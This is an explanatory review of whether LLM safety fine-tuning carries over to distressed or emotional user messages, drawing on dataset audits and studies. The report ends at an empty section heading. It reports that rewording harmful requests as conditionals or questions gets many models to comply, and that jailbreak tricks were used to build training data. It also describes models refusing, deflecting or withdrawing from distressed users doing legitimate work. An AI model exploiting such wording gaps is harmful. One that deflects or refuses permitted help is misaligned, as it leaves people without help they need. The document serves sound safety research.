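# Does safety fine-tuning generalise to emotionally charged user messages?

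## What would it mean for safety training to carry over to distressed users?

Safety fine-tuning is the part of training that teaches a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which requests to refuse, which to answer and how to treat users at risk. Developers collect prompts with good answers, or prompts with two answers and a judgement of which is better. They train the model on these examples and rely on it to apply the same principles to prompts that the examples don't include.

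Most of the example prompts appear to be calm, but many people write to chatbots while frightened, furious, grieving or suicidal. Whether safety behaviour carries over to these users depends on how a model learns that behaviour and on what "carrying over" would look like, which differs from message to message.

### How a model gets its safety behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next token a little more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

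Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush but also went on to mention John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the governor of Florida. A base model has not yet been trained to give good answers or to refuse requests it should not answer.

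Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example prompts followed by example answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. Some of them pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such refusals into a stock sentence, such as "I'm unable to assist", and a rationale for it.

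The next stage uses preference data, pairs of answers to one prompt with a judgement of which is better. In the classic version, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that the rater picks $A$ about 88% of the time. Training finds the scores that best fit the verdicts on record. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs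 themselves. The Olmo 3 recipe uses about 150,000 such pairs.

Safety training is less tidy in practice than published recipes suggest. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production models rarely make a single pass and instead keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. A company can therefore add examples of distressed users late in the process, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

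Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, which fell to 3.0% after SFT. DPO then raised the rate somewhat, and it was 3.9% for the final Instruct model, after reinforcement learning. On a second set of prompts, AILuminate, the corresponding figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The study covered only one small model, with one answer per prompt and another language model as judge. If this result is typical, most of the measured safety behaviour comes from the example answers used in SFT, so the wording of the prompts paired with those answers deserves a close look.

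### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on newsreaders might be used by somebody shouting across a kitchen. The same concern applies to language models when users phrase things differently from the training examples. Lambert describes SFT as training a model to predict the next token when the preceding text is "close to examples it has seen", which leaves open what happens when the text is less similar.

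Reward models have a similar limit. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the penalty on drifting is needed partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. But the penalty applies only to the model's answers, so users' messages can still be unlike the training prompts.

Safety training does not necessarily fail when messages differ from the training data. Models can handle misspellings, slang and odd phrasings that no developer planned for, and strong emotion may or may not be another surface variation of that kind.

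### Three kinds of message

If a tenant asks how to end a lease early, a good answer covers the notice period, any break clause and what the landlord may charge. The same tenant might ask in tears, a week after a separation, and say that every room in the flat is unbearable. A kind opening sentence would then be welcome, but the answer should still cover the same points. This is a tone-only change, meaning that the added emotion doesn't alter the substance of the correct response. Safety training has carried over if the tenant still gets that answer.

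Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, illustrate a failure in which a model answers a plainly worded request but offers only reassurance when the same task, with the same risk, is worded emotionally. They add that earlier research on needless refusals mostly used neutral wording, so it was unlikely to detect this failure.

In the second case, someone asks how far apart to space painkiller tablets. Ordinarily, the right answer is the interval on the leaflet, with a suggestion to check with a pharmacist. If the person adds that they no longer care what happens to them, a reply that gives only the interval is a bad one, even though the question is the same. The added sentence is evidence of danger, so this is risk-changing emotion, and the right reply attends to the person first. Answering both versions identically would be wrong here, although it is right in the lease case.

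The strength of a user's feeling does not determine which case a message belongs to. The tenant may be distraught but in no danger, and the sentence about no longer caring may show little emotion. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations, includes a rating guide under which "I hate living" does not count as suicidal thinking when it expresses distress about a situation without a wish to die. "I don't care if I die" does count when it comes with reckless behaviour and the loss of things that protect a person. By that standard, the sentence in the tablet example does not establish suicidal thinking on its own, but it is ample reason to ask the user about it.

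A crisis message, one that signals a risk of serious harm to the writer or to someone else, may contain no request for a model to fulfil or refuse. The survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used the message "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it". Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, stress that such a disclosure differs from a request for self-harm instructions both in what the writer is doing and in what a good reply is. Suicide-prevention guidance, as they summarise it, recommends acknowledging the distress, staying engaged and connecting the person with support, and a model that has learned only when to refuse has not learned to do any of these.

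*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) collects evidence that people often disclose distress indirectly and gradually, and that the way they express it varies between groups. In a representative survey of Americans, men reported more outbursts of anger, misuse of drugs or alcohol, and risky behaviour than women did. An ethnography of women in a South Indian community found that bodily complaints were an important way to communicate distress. A message that seems rude, or that complains of headaches, may therefore come from someone at risk.

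### What counts as a failure

Across these cases a model can go wrong in at least five ways.

- It refuses or deflects a harmless request. The tearful tenant gets sympathy, perhaps a helpline number, and nothing about the lease. A reply that acknowledges the feelings and skips the question is an empathetic deflection.
- It fulfils a harmful request, for instance one that a desperate writer has wrapped in a plea.
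- It misses the risk, and answers the tablet question as though the last sentence were not there.
- It names the risk without directing the user to help. The reply remarks that the writer sounds suicidal and offers no route to a person or a service.
- It withdraws from the conversation. The reply declares the subject off limits and leaves the writer with no reason to go on.

Researchers usually measure safety behaviour by the benign refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model fails to answer, and the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. These rates cover the first two failures, but they cover the first only if "refusal" is defined broadly enough. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) includes implicit failures to engage and replies that steer to another topic in its definition. A method that only counts stock phrases such as "I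 can't help with that" would record an empathetic deflection as a success.

Neither number captures the other three failures. If a model overlooks the danger in the tablet message and answers the question, the benign refusal rate counts this as good behaviour because the question looks harmless. A reply that names the risk and then stops is not a refusal. Withdrawal can look like one, but if the user made no request, there was nothing to refuse, and a scoring rule designed for harmful prompts would mark the reply as safe. *PsychoSafe* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the training methods, which largely treat safety as a choice between two outcomes and leave out the responses in between.

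Goel and colleagues show that a model can refuse less often without giving safer replies. They gave eight models real social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, sometimes with a label that identified the content. On Reddit posts, the label cut the share of replies in which Llama-3.1-8B refused or failed to engage from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share with at least one flagged fault, such as inattention or wrong information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Instructions that the team developed with clinicians worked better, lowering the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

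The same team used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none related to suicide, to find an internal pattern that accompanies refusal. In the two models that refused most, the pattern also predicted which suicidal disclosures the model would refuse. When they suppressed it, explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the replies that replaced them were usually no safer and often worse. Refusal, which works well against harmful requests, had therefore generalised to people in crisis, for whom it was the wrong response, so transfer is desirable only when the behaviour suits the new case.

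There is already some agreement on how a model should respond to the disclosure above. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the aim as recognising distress, calming the conversation and guiding people to professional care when appropriate. Users' preferences complicate this a little. Participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* ranked six possible replies to the disclosure, and their top choice was the one that acknowledges the user and then shows crisis resources. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% last. The people least likely to need resources and handoffs seemed to favour them most. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked them an average of 1.30 places above continued conversation, but the gap was only 0.07 among those with two or more risk markers.

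### The hypothesis and its rival

One hypothesis is that safety behaviour learned mainly from neutral messages weakens or is misapplied when users write in distress, and that training on emotionally charged examples would fix much of the problem. The rival hypothesis is that safety fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to the request and any signs of danger in a message, whatever its tone, so behaviour learned from neutral messages already carries over to distressed users.

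There is some support for the view that safety training carries over to distressed users. Lambert reports that training on human preferences generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, perhaps because it teaches what makes one whole answer better than another instead of which token comes next. This supports the view only by analogy, because a change in a user's mood is different from a change in domain.

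Bad replies to distressed users would not confirm the hypothesis either, because a model may handle a crisis badly if it was never taught the right response in any tone. There is plenty of evidence of such replies. For example, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found both missed risk and withdrawal in an open model. To attribute bad replies to emotional wording, one has to show that the model responds well when the user expresses the same need calmly, and stops doing so when the message becomes emotional.

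OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The estimate comes from the company's own classifiers and has not been independently verified.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research has paid little attention to the emotional side of chatbot use. The position paper proposes the term "affective safety" for risks that arise because humans have emotions. It sorts the harms into three groups: a system gradually influences a person's feelings, a system misreads the emotions of whole social groups, or attachment to a machine displaces attachment to people. The paper argues that research on these harms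 is scattered and that existing safety frameworks treat them narrowly or not at all. It cites a review of 144 open safety datasets, in which the vast majority deal with dangerous, toxic, biased or privacy-invading content and few touch on emotional harm.

That count concerns the datasets' subjects, so it cannot show whether their prompts are calm. Ifländer and colleagues also concede that current frameworks mostly cover harm from a single bad reply, and they see the larger gap in coverage of harm that builds up over weeks or months. Their remark about preference data is more relevant to distressed users. They note that raters judge one reply at a time and reward warmth, validation and agreement. A model trained on such ratings could plausibly learn to offer comfort when the person needed an answer or a direct question about safety.

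Nobody can yet say how much harm results from this. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of the 29 that examined chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested models on invented cases or benchmarks. Those tests show that models can respond badly in high-risk situations, but they do not measure how the replies affect people. The one survey among the 29 suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. The reviewers also warn that the invented messages may not resemble what real users type, which would give the tests the same weakness that the hypothesis attributes to the training data.

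## How much emotional language does safety training data contain?

The hypothesis assumes that few training prompts come from people in distress. Nobody appears to have measured this, but researchers' descriptions of how they produced the main open datasets make the assumption plausible for the safety portions. Those portions do mention self-harm, but mostly in requests that the model should refuse.

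### Crowdworkers as attackers

Many later collections borrow from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. It holds about 160,000 annotated samples, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). Crowdworkers wrote the prompts, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the collection, describes their instructions. For the helpful part, they had to ask a model for advice or assistance. For the harmless part, they had to get harmful answers from it, with no explicit guidelines on what counted as harm.

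Workers asked to provoke bad answers have little reason to write like frightened people, except as a trick. The helpful part of HH-RLHF probably contains more genuine worry, because people who ask for advice often describe their own problems. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that HH-RLHF lacks the topic labels of later collections. Finding the share that concerns self-harm would therefore require a new count.

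*Granite Guardian* (2024) traces the prompts in a second collection, BeaverTails, to the attack prompts and one other dataset. A small model, Alpaca-7B, generated the answers. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the larger version has 333,963 annotated question-and-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts. Its wording is therefore far less varied than its size suggests. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) counts 83,400 preference entries in PKU-SafeRLHF, which reuses BeaverTails prompts.

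*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) lists self-harm as one of 14 harm categories in BeaverTails and psychological harm as one of 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Even the exact share of examples in these categories would not show how many writers sound distressed. BeaverTails labels each question and answer together, so a pair can be labelled as self-harm because the answer encourages it, regardless of the question's tone.

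Meta similarly instructed the safety annotators for its private data to focus on adversarial prompts, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

### Requests written by GPT-4

Newer open recipes rely much less on crowdworkers. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a public recipe for turning base models into assistants, which uses 939,344 SFT prompts. About 12% of these (110,983) are safety prompts from three datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each, and CoCoNot supplies about 11,000 requests that a model should not simply carry out, for instance because they are incomplete or treat the model as a human.

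Ettinger and colleagues reused these safety prompts for Olmo 3. The Instruct model's SFT data include 110,295 of them, about 5% of the total, and they make up about 10% of the prompts listed for its preference stage. Two of the best-documented models therefore share nearly the same safety prompts, so any gap in the tones those prompts cover would affect both.

For the plainly harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024, *WildGuard*) listed narrow topics by hand and told GPT-4 to write three "requests that should be refused by a language model" about each. They told it to make the requests specific and realistic, but did not mention the user's mood. For the harmless prompts, GPT-4 wrote questions that only look dangerous, such as how to strike a match without getting burnt, or that raise a sensitive topic safely. The team then disguised many prompts of both kinds with two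 to seven tricks taken from real attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Only 1,888 of the 86,759 training items, or about 2%, came from real conversations.

Prompts in safety training data are typically instructions or impersonal questions. In one published example, the user tells the model to imply that all Japanese people are workaholics. In another, the user writes in the first person, but as a pretext, claiming to be a novelist who wants darker themes for a mystery. If the manipulation tactics borrowed for this data include emotional pleas, some of the strong emotion a model sees in training will be a sign of manipulation.

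The category closest to emotionally charged messages is "Mental Health & Over-Reliance Crisis", which has 1,813 training entries, about 2.4% of the synthetic entries that Rao and colleagues count by topic. All of them are harmful requests by design. A prompt can ask for text that would hurt a vulnerable person without sounding as though a vulnerable person wrote it. A disclosure with no request does not fit the instruction that GPT-4 received.

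Messages from distressed users could still appear outside the safety portion of the training data. The Olmo 3 Instruct mix includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and some of the people who wrote them were presumably angry, grieving or afraid. These prompts count as general chat, so a search of only the safety portion would miss them.

### How to measure the tone

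Existing comparisons of preference data look at properties other than emotional tone. For example, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) examines scale, label errors and how informative the pairs are. Researchers could audit emotional tone in five steps, using existing tools.

1. Draw a random sample of distinct prompts from each source separately. Crowdworkers' attacks, GPT-4's requests and real chats probably differ, and a pooled figure would conceal this.
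2. Score each prompt for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is), with a classifier that researchers have validated against human ratings.
3. Mark whether the writer expresses distress of their own. A calm request for poison may score as unpleasant, and an excited football fan scores as agitated, so the first two scores cannot identify distress. The mark should also separate sincere distress from a fictional character's or an obvious pretext, as far as the text allows.
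4. Have people read a random selection of both the flagged and the unflagged prompts without seeing the classifier's verdict.
5. Use their readings to correct the classifier's count, and report each share with an interval.

The human check matters because models are unreliable at this kind of classification. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 15,869 posts about mental health in safe, borderline and unsafe versions. Four Llama models then sorted the versions into those classes. Without examples, they were right 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Three labelled examples per class raised accuracy to between 78% and 87%. A answer counted as right if it matched the version GPT-3.5 was asked to write, so agreement with human readers could be higher or lower.

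*Beyond Simulations* offers a method for the checking stage. Its authors, several of whom work for the maker of the mental health app Ash, refined a language model judge against clinical psychologists' ratings and ran it four times over 20,000 conversations with the app. Two psychologists reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the app's own classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. This design suited a search for failures in the app, but it could not find cases that both tools missed, so a tone audit also needs people to read unflagged prompts.

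The correction in the last step is simple. Suppose that a share $p$ of prompts is truly distressed, that the classifier catches a share $s$ of these, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The share it flags is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If auditors find 10 distressed prompts in a sample of 2,000, the estimated share is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 0.9%. If they find none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.15%.

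### Who decides which answer is better

A dataset with many distressed prompts could still train the wrong behaviour if the people ranking the answers had different priorities from the people who need them. In the helpful part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* explains that in the harmless part they considered only which answer was more harmful. A flat refusal does well under that rule because it contains little that looks harmful, whereas any sentence in a reply that engages with a suicidal person can be harmful.

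BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a cold but harmless answer can rank low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness. BeaverTails workers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but their rankings were noisier. When comparing two answers, they agreed only 61% of the time on which was less harmful and 62% on which was more helpful, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

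Ettinger and colleagues used models to generate preference pairs for Olmo 3. In one kind of pair, a large model's answer automatically counts as better than a tiny model's. In the other, a GPT model judges several answers and the worst becomes the rejected one. Any habit of the large model, such as rushing to give a helpline number, can become part of the preferred behaviour. The team also observed that GPT judges tend to favour longer answers, whereas somebody having a panic attack may want a short one. It limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

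A calm rater doesn't feel the user's fear or find out what happened after the reply. A list of resources can look responsible to the rater, while the user may experience it as a dismissal. In the survey on replies to a suicidal disclosure, people at lower risk were keener on resources and handoffs than people at higher risk. This supports the concern only by analogy, because the respondents were not annotating training data.

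*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether raters' own emotional state might also affect a model. It proposes comparing the model's answers to distressed and neutral prompts, using posts from peer support communities as a human baseline, and predicts that the effect will appear mainly in answers to the distressed prompts.

Clinicians would apply other standards, such as whether the reply checks for immediate danger, but they would not all rank replies the same way either. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

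### Distress in real use

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates appear to be the latest of their kind. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on them in August 2026.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

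In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Some people appear in more than one row. NPR estimated 1.35 million people by applying the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users, which assumes that the rate has not changed as ChatGPT has grown.

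These figures cover only signs of risk, so they leave out the tearful tenant and most other upset users. Surveys suggest that a much larger group has emotional needs. NPR cites one in which three in ten American adults said they use digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health, and another that put the figure for teenagers and young adults at up to one in five. Neither survey measures how many messages express strong feeling. Rates also depend on the product. The results in *Beyond Simulations* imply that its judge flagged roughly 4% of conversations with Ash for possible suicidal or self-harm content, which is unsurprising because people use the app to talk about their mental health.

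Rare events are hard to count accurately even in large samples. OpenAI classifies a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans by topic, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). If 0.05% of messages showed suicidal signs, the sample would contain about 500, and chance alone would shift that count by only about 9% either way. But a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other messages would flag 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, giving an apparent rate of 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. The formula above can correct this, but only if the auditors know the false alarm rate very precisely. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

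By the same arithmetic, ordinary chat data would supply little crisis language. If suicidal signs were as common in the 302,406 WildChat prompts used for Olmo 3 as OpenAI estimates they are in ChatGPT messages, about 150 of those prompts would contain them, in an SFT set of more than two million. The true number could be quite different, since WildChat's users are not a random sample of ChatGPT's. Safety data may contain far more about mental health than real traffic does, but they seem to lack messages written in the first person by someone who is suffering.

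That conclusion applies only to public datasets, because the large laboratories do not publish the safety data behind their current models. OpenAI says that clinicians wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts as part of its work on the October 2025 update, so its training data may well include many examples of distressed users. If ChatGPT responds badly to such a user, outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on too few examples or learned the wrong thing from many.

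## Why would safety behaviour depend on how a message is worded?

If distressed messages are rare in the training data, a model can handle them badly without much affecting the average error that developers measure. Whether it does depends on which features of a message it has learned to respond to.

### How an average hides rare messages

Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that a model responds wrongly to a message $x$. Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ be how common that message is in the training data and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ how common it is in use. The expected error in use is then

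$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The right-hand sum runs over the training data but gives each message a weight $w(x)$, so a message that is twice as common in use as in training counts double. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method, called importance weighting, gives the correct error as long as the training data cover everything that comes up in use.

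Take an invented case in which distressed messages are much rarer in training than in the conversations where safety behaviour matters.

| Message | Share of training | Share of use | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.5% | 80% | 0.80 | 2% |
| Distressed | 0.5% | 20% | 40 | 20% |

A developer who tests the model on fresh prompts from the training mix will measure an error rate of $0.995 \times 2\% + 0.005 \times 20\% = 2.09\%$. The error rate in use is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\%$, about 2.7 times as high.

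The same arithmetic affects what the model learns. If training removed every error on distressed messages, the average error would fall by only 0.1 percentage points on the training mix, but by 4 points in use. Training reduces the average error over its own examples, so it gives little weight to distressed messages, even though improving on them would benefit users most.

A developer who knows the weights can correct the estimate, but the correction is unreliable when it depends on very few examples. A test set of 1,000 prompts from this training mix would contain about five distressed messages. If the model's true error rate on such messages were 20%, it would still get all five right about a third of the time, and the corrected estimate would then be near 1.6% instead of 5.6%. *Mandoline* (2021), which presents a method for evaluating models under distribution shift, describes the same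 problem. A few examples with very high weights reduce the effective sample size, and in some of the paper's simulations the reweighted estimate was worse than one that ignored the shift.

Reweighting fails altogether if the training data contain no distressed messages, because there are no such examples to weight. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is then always lower than the true error. In the example, the weighted sum would be 1.6%, however badly the model treated distressed users.

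They also illustrate why missing data do not always cause failure. In a toy problem, a model had to separate red points from blue ones across four squares, but its training data came from only two of them. The rule it learned with importance weighting worked well in the other two squares in one version of the problem and failed completely in another. A developer could not tell which version applied by looking only at the two familiar squares. As a remedy, the team added a few examples from the missing squares to the training data. Adding emotional messages, as recommended under the hypothesis, is a similar remedy.

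The 20% error rate on distressed messages is an assumption of the example, and the formula does not predict that errors will be more common on such messages. If the model made errors on 2% of both kinds of message, the error rate in use would also be 2%. The formula also takes the definition of an error as given, so it cannot correct for raters who reward the wrong replies.

### How a model learns the wrong cue

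More than one rule can fit the examples in a safety dataset. Suppose every harmful request in the dataset is a calm command. A model could learn to refuse all harmful requests or only those phrased as calm commands, and its training error would be the same either way. The two rules differ only when a harmful request is phrased another way, and a model that has learned the narrower rule will then comply.

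Surface cues can also cause needless refusals. If most emotional pleas in the training data are attempts at manipulation, the model may learn to treat pleading as a sign of harm and refuse a tearful tenant's harmless request. Having too few sincere emotional messages in the training data could therefore make a model too compliant or too cautious, depending on what the few emotional examples contain.

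Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that an arbitrary word can become such a cue. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. In the text used late in its pretraining, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that text and trained the model again. When they forced the retrained model to begin its answers to maths problems with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. When they forced the retrained model to begin with "Okay", it solved 38.3%.

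A similar edit worked for words in the prompt. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy from 6% to 17%. The phrase doesn't describe a method of reasoning, so its effect must come from the text that surrounded it in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also tested the unedited base model on 200 unsafe requests. When its answers had to begin with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% were harmful. When they had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", only 0.2% were. The team didn't edit the training data to produce these cues. The experiment shows that safety behaviour can depend on trivial features of the text, but the cues were in the model's own answers, so it does not test the wording of the user's message.

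### The closest controlled evidence

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) varied the grammatical mood of user requests, meaning whether they were phrased as commands, questions or statements. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look harmful, all written as commands. They then used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rewrite each request in seven other grammatical forms while keeping its meaning.

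The team tested 16 open models, two sizes from each of eight families, and sampled ten answers to every harmful prompt. They counted a prompt as a failure if at least one of the ten answers fulfilled the request. This gives much higher figures than the share of individual answers that comply, since a model that complied on 10% of independent attempts would fail on about 65% of prompts. A classifier judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 91.7% of a sample of 120. In nine of the ten disagreements, the classifier recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance, so the reported rates may be slightly too low.

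All 16 models were less safe when the request was not a command, and least safe when it was worded as a conditional, which presents the request as a hypothetical. The gap in failure rate between conditionals and commands ranged from 15 percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, to 71 points, for the smaller Apertus model. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the larger model had the bigger gap.

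Results from Klerings and colleagues suggest that the models still represented the harm in unfamiliar wording but did not act on it. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity while the models read the prompts, averaged it separately for harmful and harmless commands, and classified new prompts by which average they resembled more. This method was right about 70% of the time, both for commands and for the other seven forms. If the models had failed to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording, accuracy should have dropped for those forms, but it did not drop enough to explain the large differences in compliance. However, 70% is only moderately better than guessing, and a small decline could go unnoticed with so few prompts.

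A further experiment found part of the cause inside Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. The team identified an internal feature that responds to commands and strengthened it while the model read harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands. The model then refused all 97 of the requests it had previously fulfilled. Strengthening randomly chosen features changed only about 18% of the answers. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless look-alikes it had previously answered.

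Three of the models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands with no suggestion of harm. Their refusals therefore seem to depend on signs of harm combined with the form of a command, much like the narrower rule in the example above.

A likely reason is that most training prompts are commands. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data for three model families and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the prompts for Olmo 3, 59% to 81% for Apertus and 60% to 82% for Tulu 3, depending on the training stage.

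The safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data were more balanced, yet those models still had the weakness. The team concludes that the bias in the rest of the data was too strong. If tone works the same way, adding messages from distressed users to the safety examples may not be enough if the other roughly 90% of prompts stay calm. But the count only separates commands from questions, so the safety examples could contain many ordinary questions and still very few conditionals.

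### Retraining with varied wording

To test whether the training data cause the weakness, the team trained three versions of the base Llama-3.1-8B model, each on a tenth of the Tulu 3 SFT mix. The first was trained without safety examples, the second with safety examples written as commands, and the third with safety examples in varied forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the second and third versions, which would be roughly 900 prompts each.

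The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version fulfilled at least once in ten attempts. The lease sentences are invented examples of the forms.

| Form | Illustration | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to end a lease early. | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | I'd like to know how to end a lease early. | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to end a lease early, how would they do it? | 90 | 85 | 8 |
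| Noun phrase | Methods for the early termination of a lease | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | How do tenants end a lease early? | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | How did tenants end a lease early? | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | How will tenants end a lease early? | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | How is a lease ended early? | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety training on commands alone carried over unevenly to the other seven forms. It worked as well as training on varied examples for statements, barely affected conditionals, and fell in between for the rest. Across all seven, it achieved about 38% of the improvement that varied training did. An experiment on emotion could report the same kind of transfer ratio.

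But varied training also raised the failure rate for commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this was because the varied set contained fewer harmful commands to refuse, while the rest of the training data still rewarded the model for obeying commands. They add that the effect may weaken with more training data. Scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed, but the results for the retrained models do not include a refusal rate for harmless requests, so the varied examples could have increased needless refusals.

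This is strong evidence that wording in the safety data affects later behaviour, since the three versions differed only in their safety examples. It does not show that variety in general makes a model robust, because the third version was tested only on the eight forms it had trained on, and the same language model rewrote both the varied examples and the test prompts. The equivalent result for emotion would be that training on frightened messages helps with frightened messages, but an angry or grieving user might still get a bad reply.

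The weakness seems to arise early. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages narrowed the gap for some forms of message and widened it for others. An existing defence, which trains models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer, reduced the largest gap in Gemma-2 9B only from 25 to 19 points.

### Why grammar is only an analogy

Rewording a command as a question should not change whether a model refuses. The analogy to emotional messages applies only when the emotion changes just the tone, because emotion that is evidence of danger, as in the painkiller example, should change the response.

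A grammatical rewrite changes the request itself, but an upset user often leaves the request as it was and adds sentences about their situation. Miao and colleagues test emotion directly by putting a first-person statement of feeling in front of an unchanged request. If a model relies on the form of a command as its cue, that cue would still be present in those messages.

Real distress may also change a message's grammar. An embarrassed person might ask on behalf of a hypothetical friend, and someone in despair might make statements without asking a question. These users could get worse replies because of their grammar, even if their emotion had no effect on the model. A test of emotion has to keep the grammatical form constant so that the effect of grammar isn't mistaken for the effect of emotion.

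*Mood Matters* also mainly measures whether models fulfil harmful requests. For distressed users, it may matter more whether models deflect with empathy or miss signs of risk, and the grammar results don't show how often either would happen.

### Can reward models score replies to distressed users?

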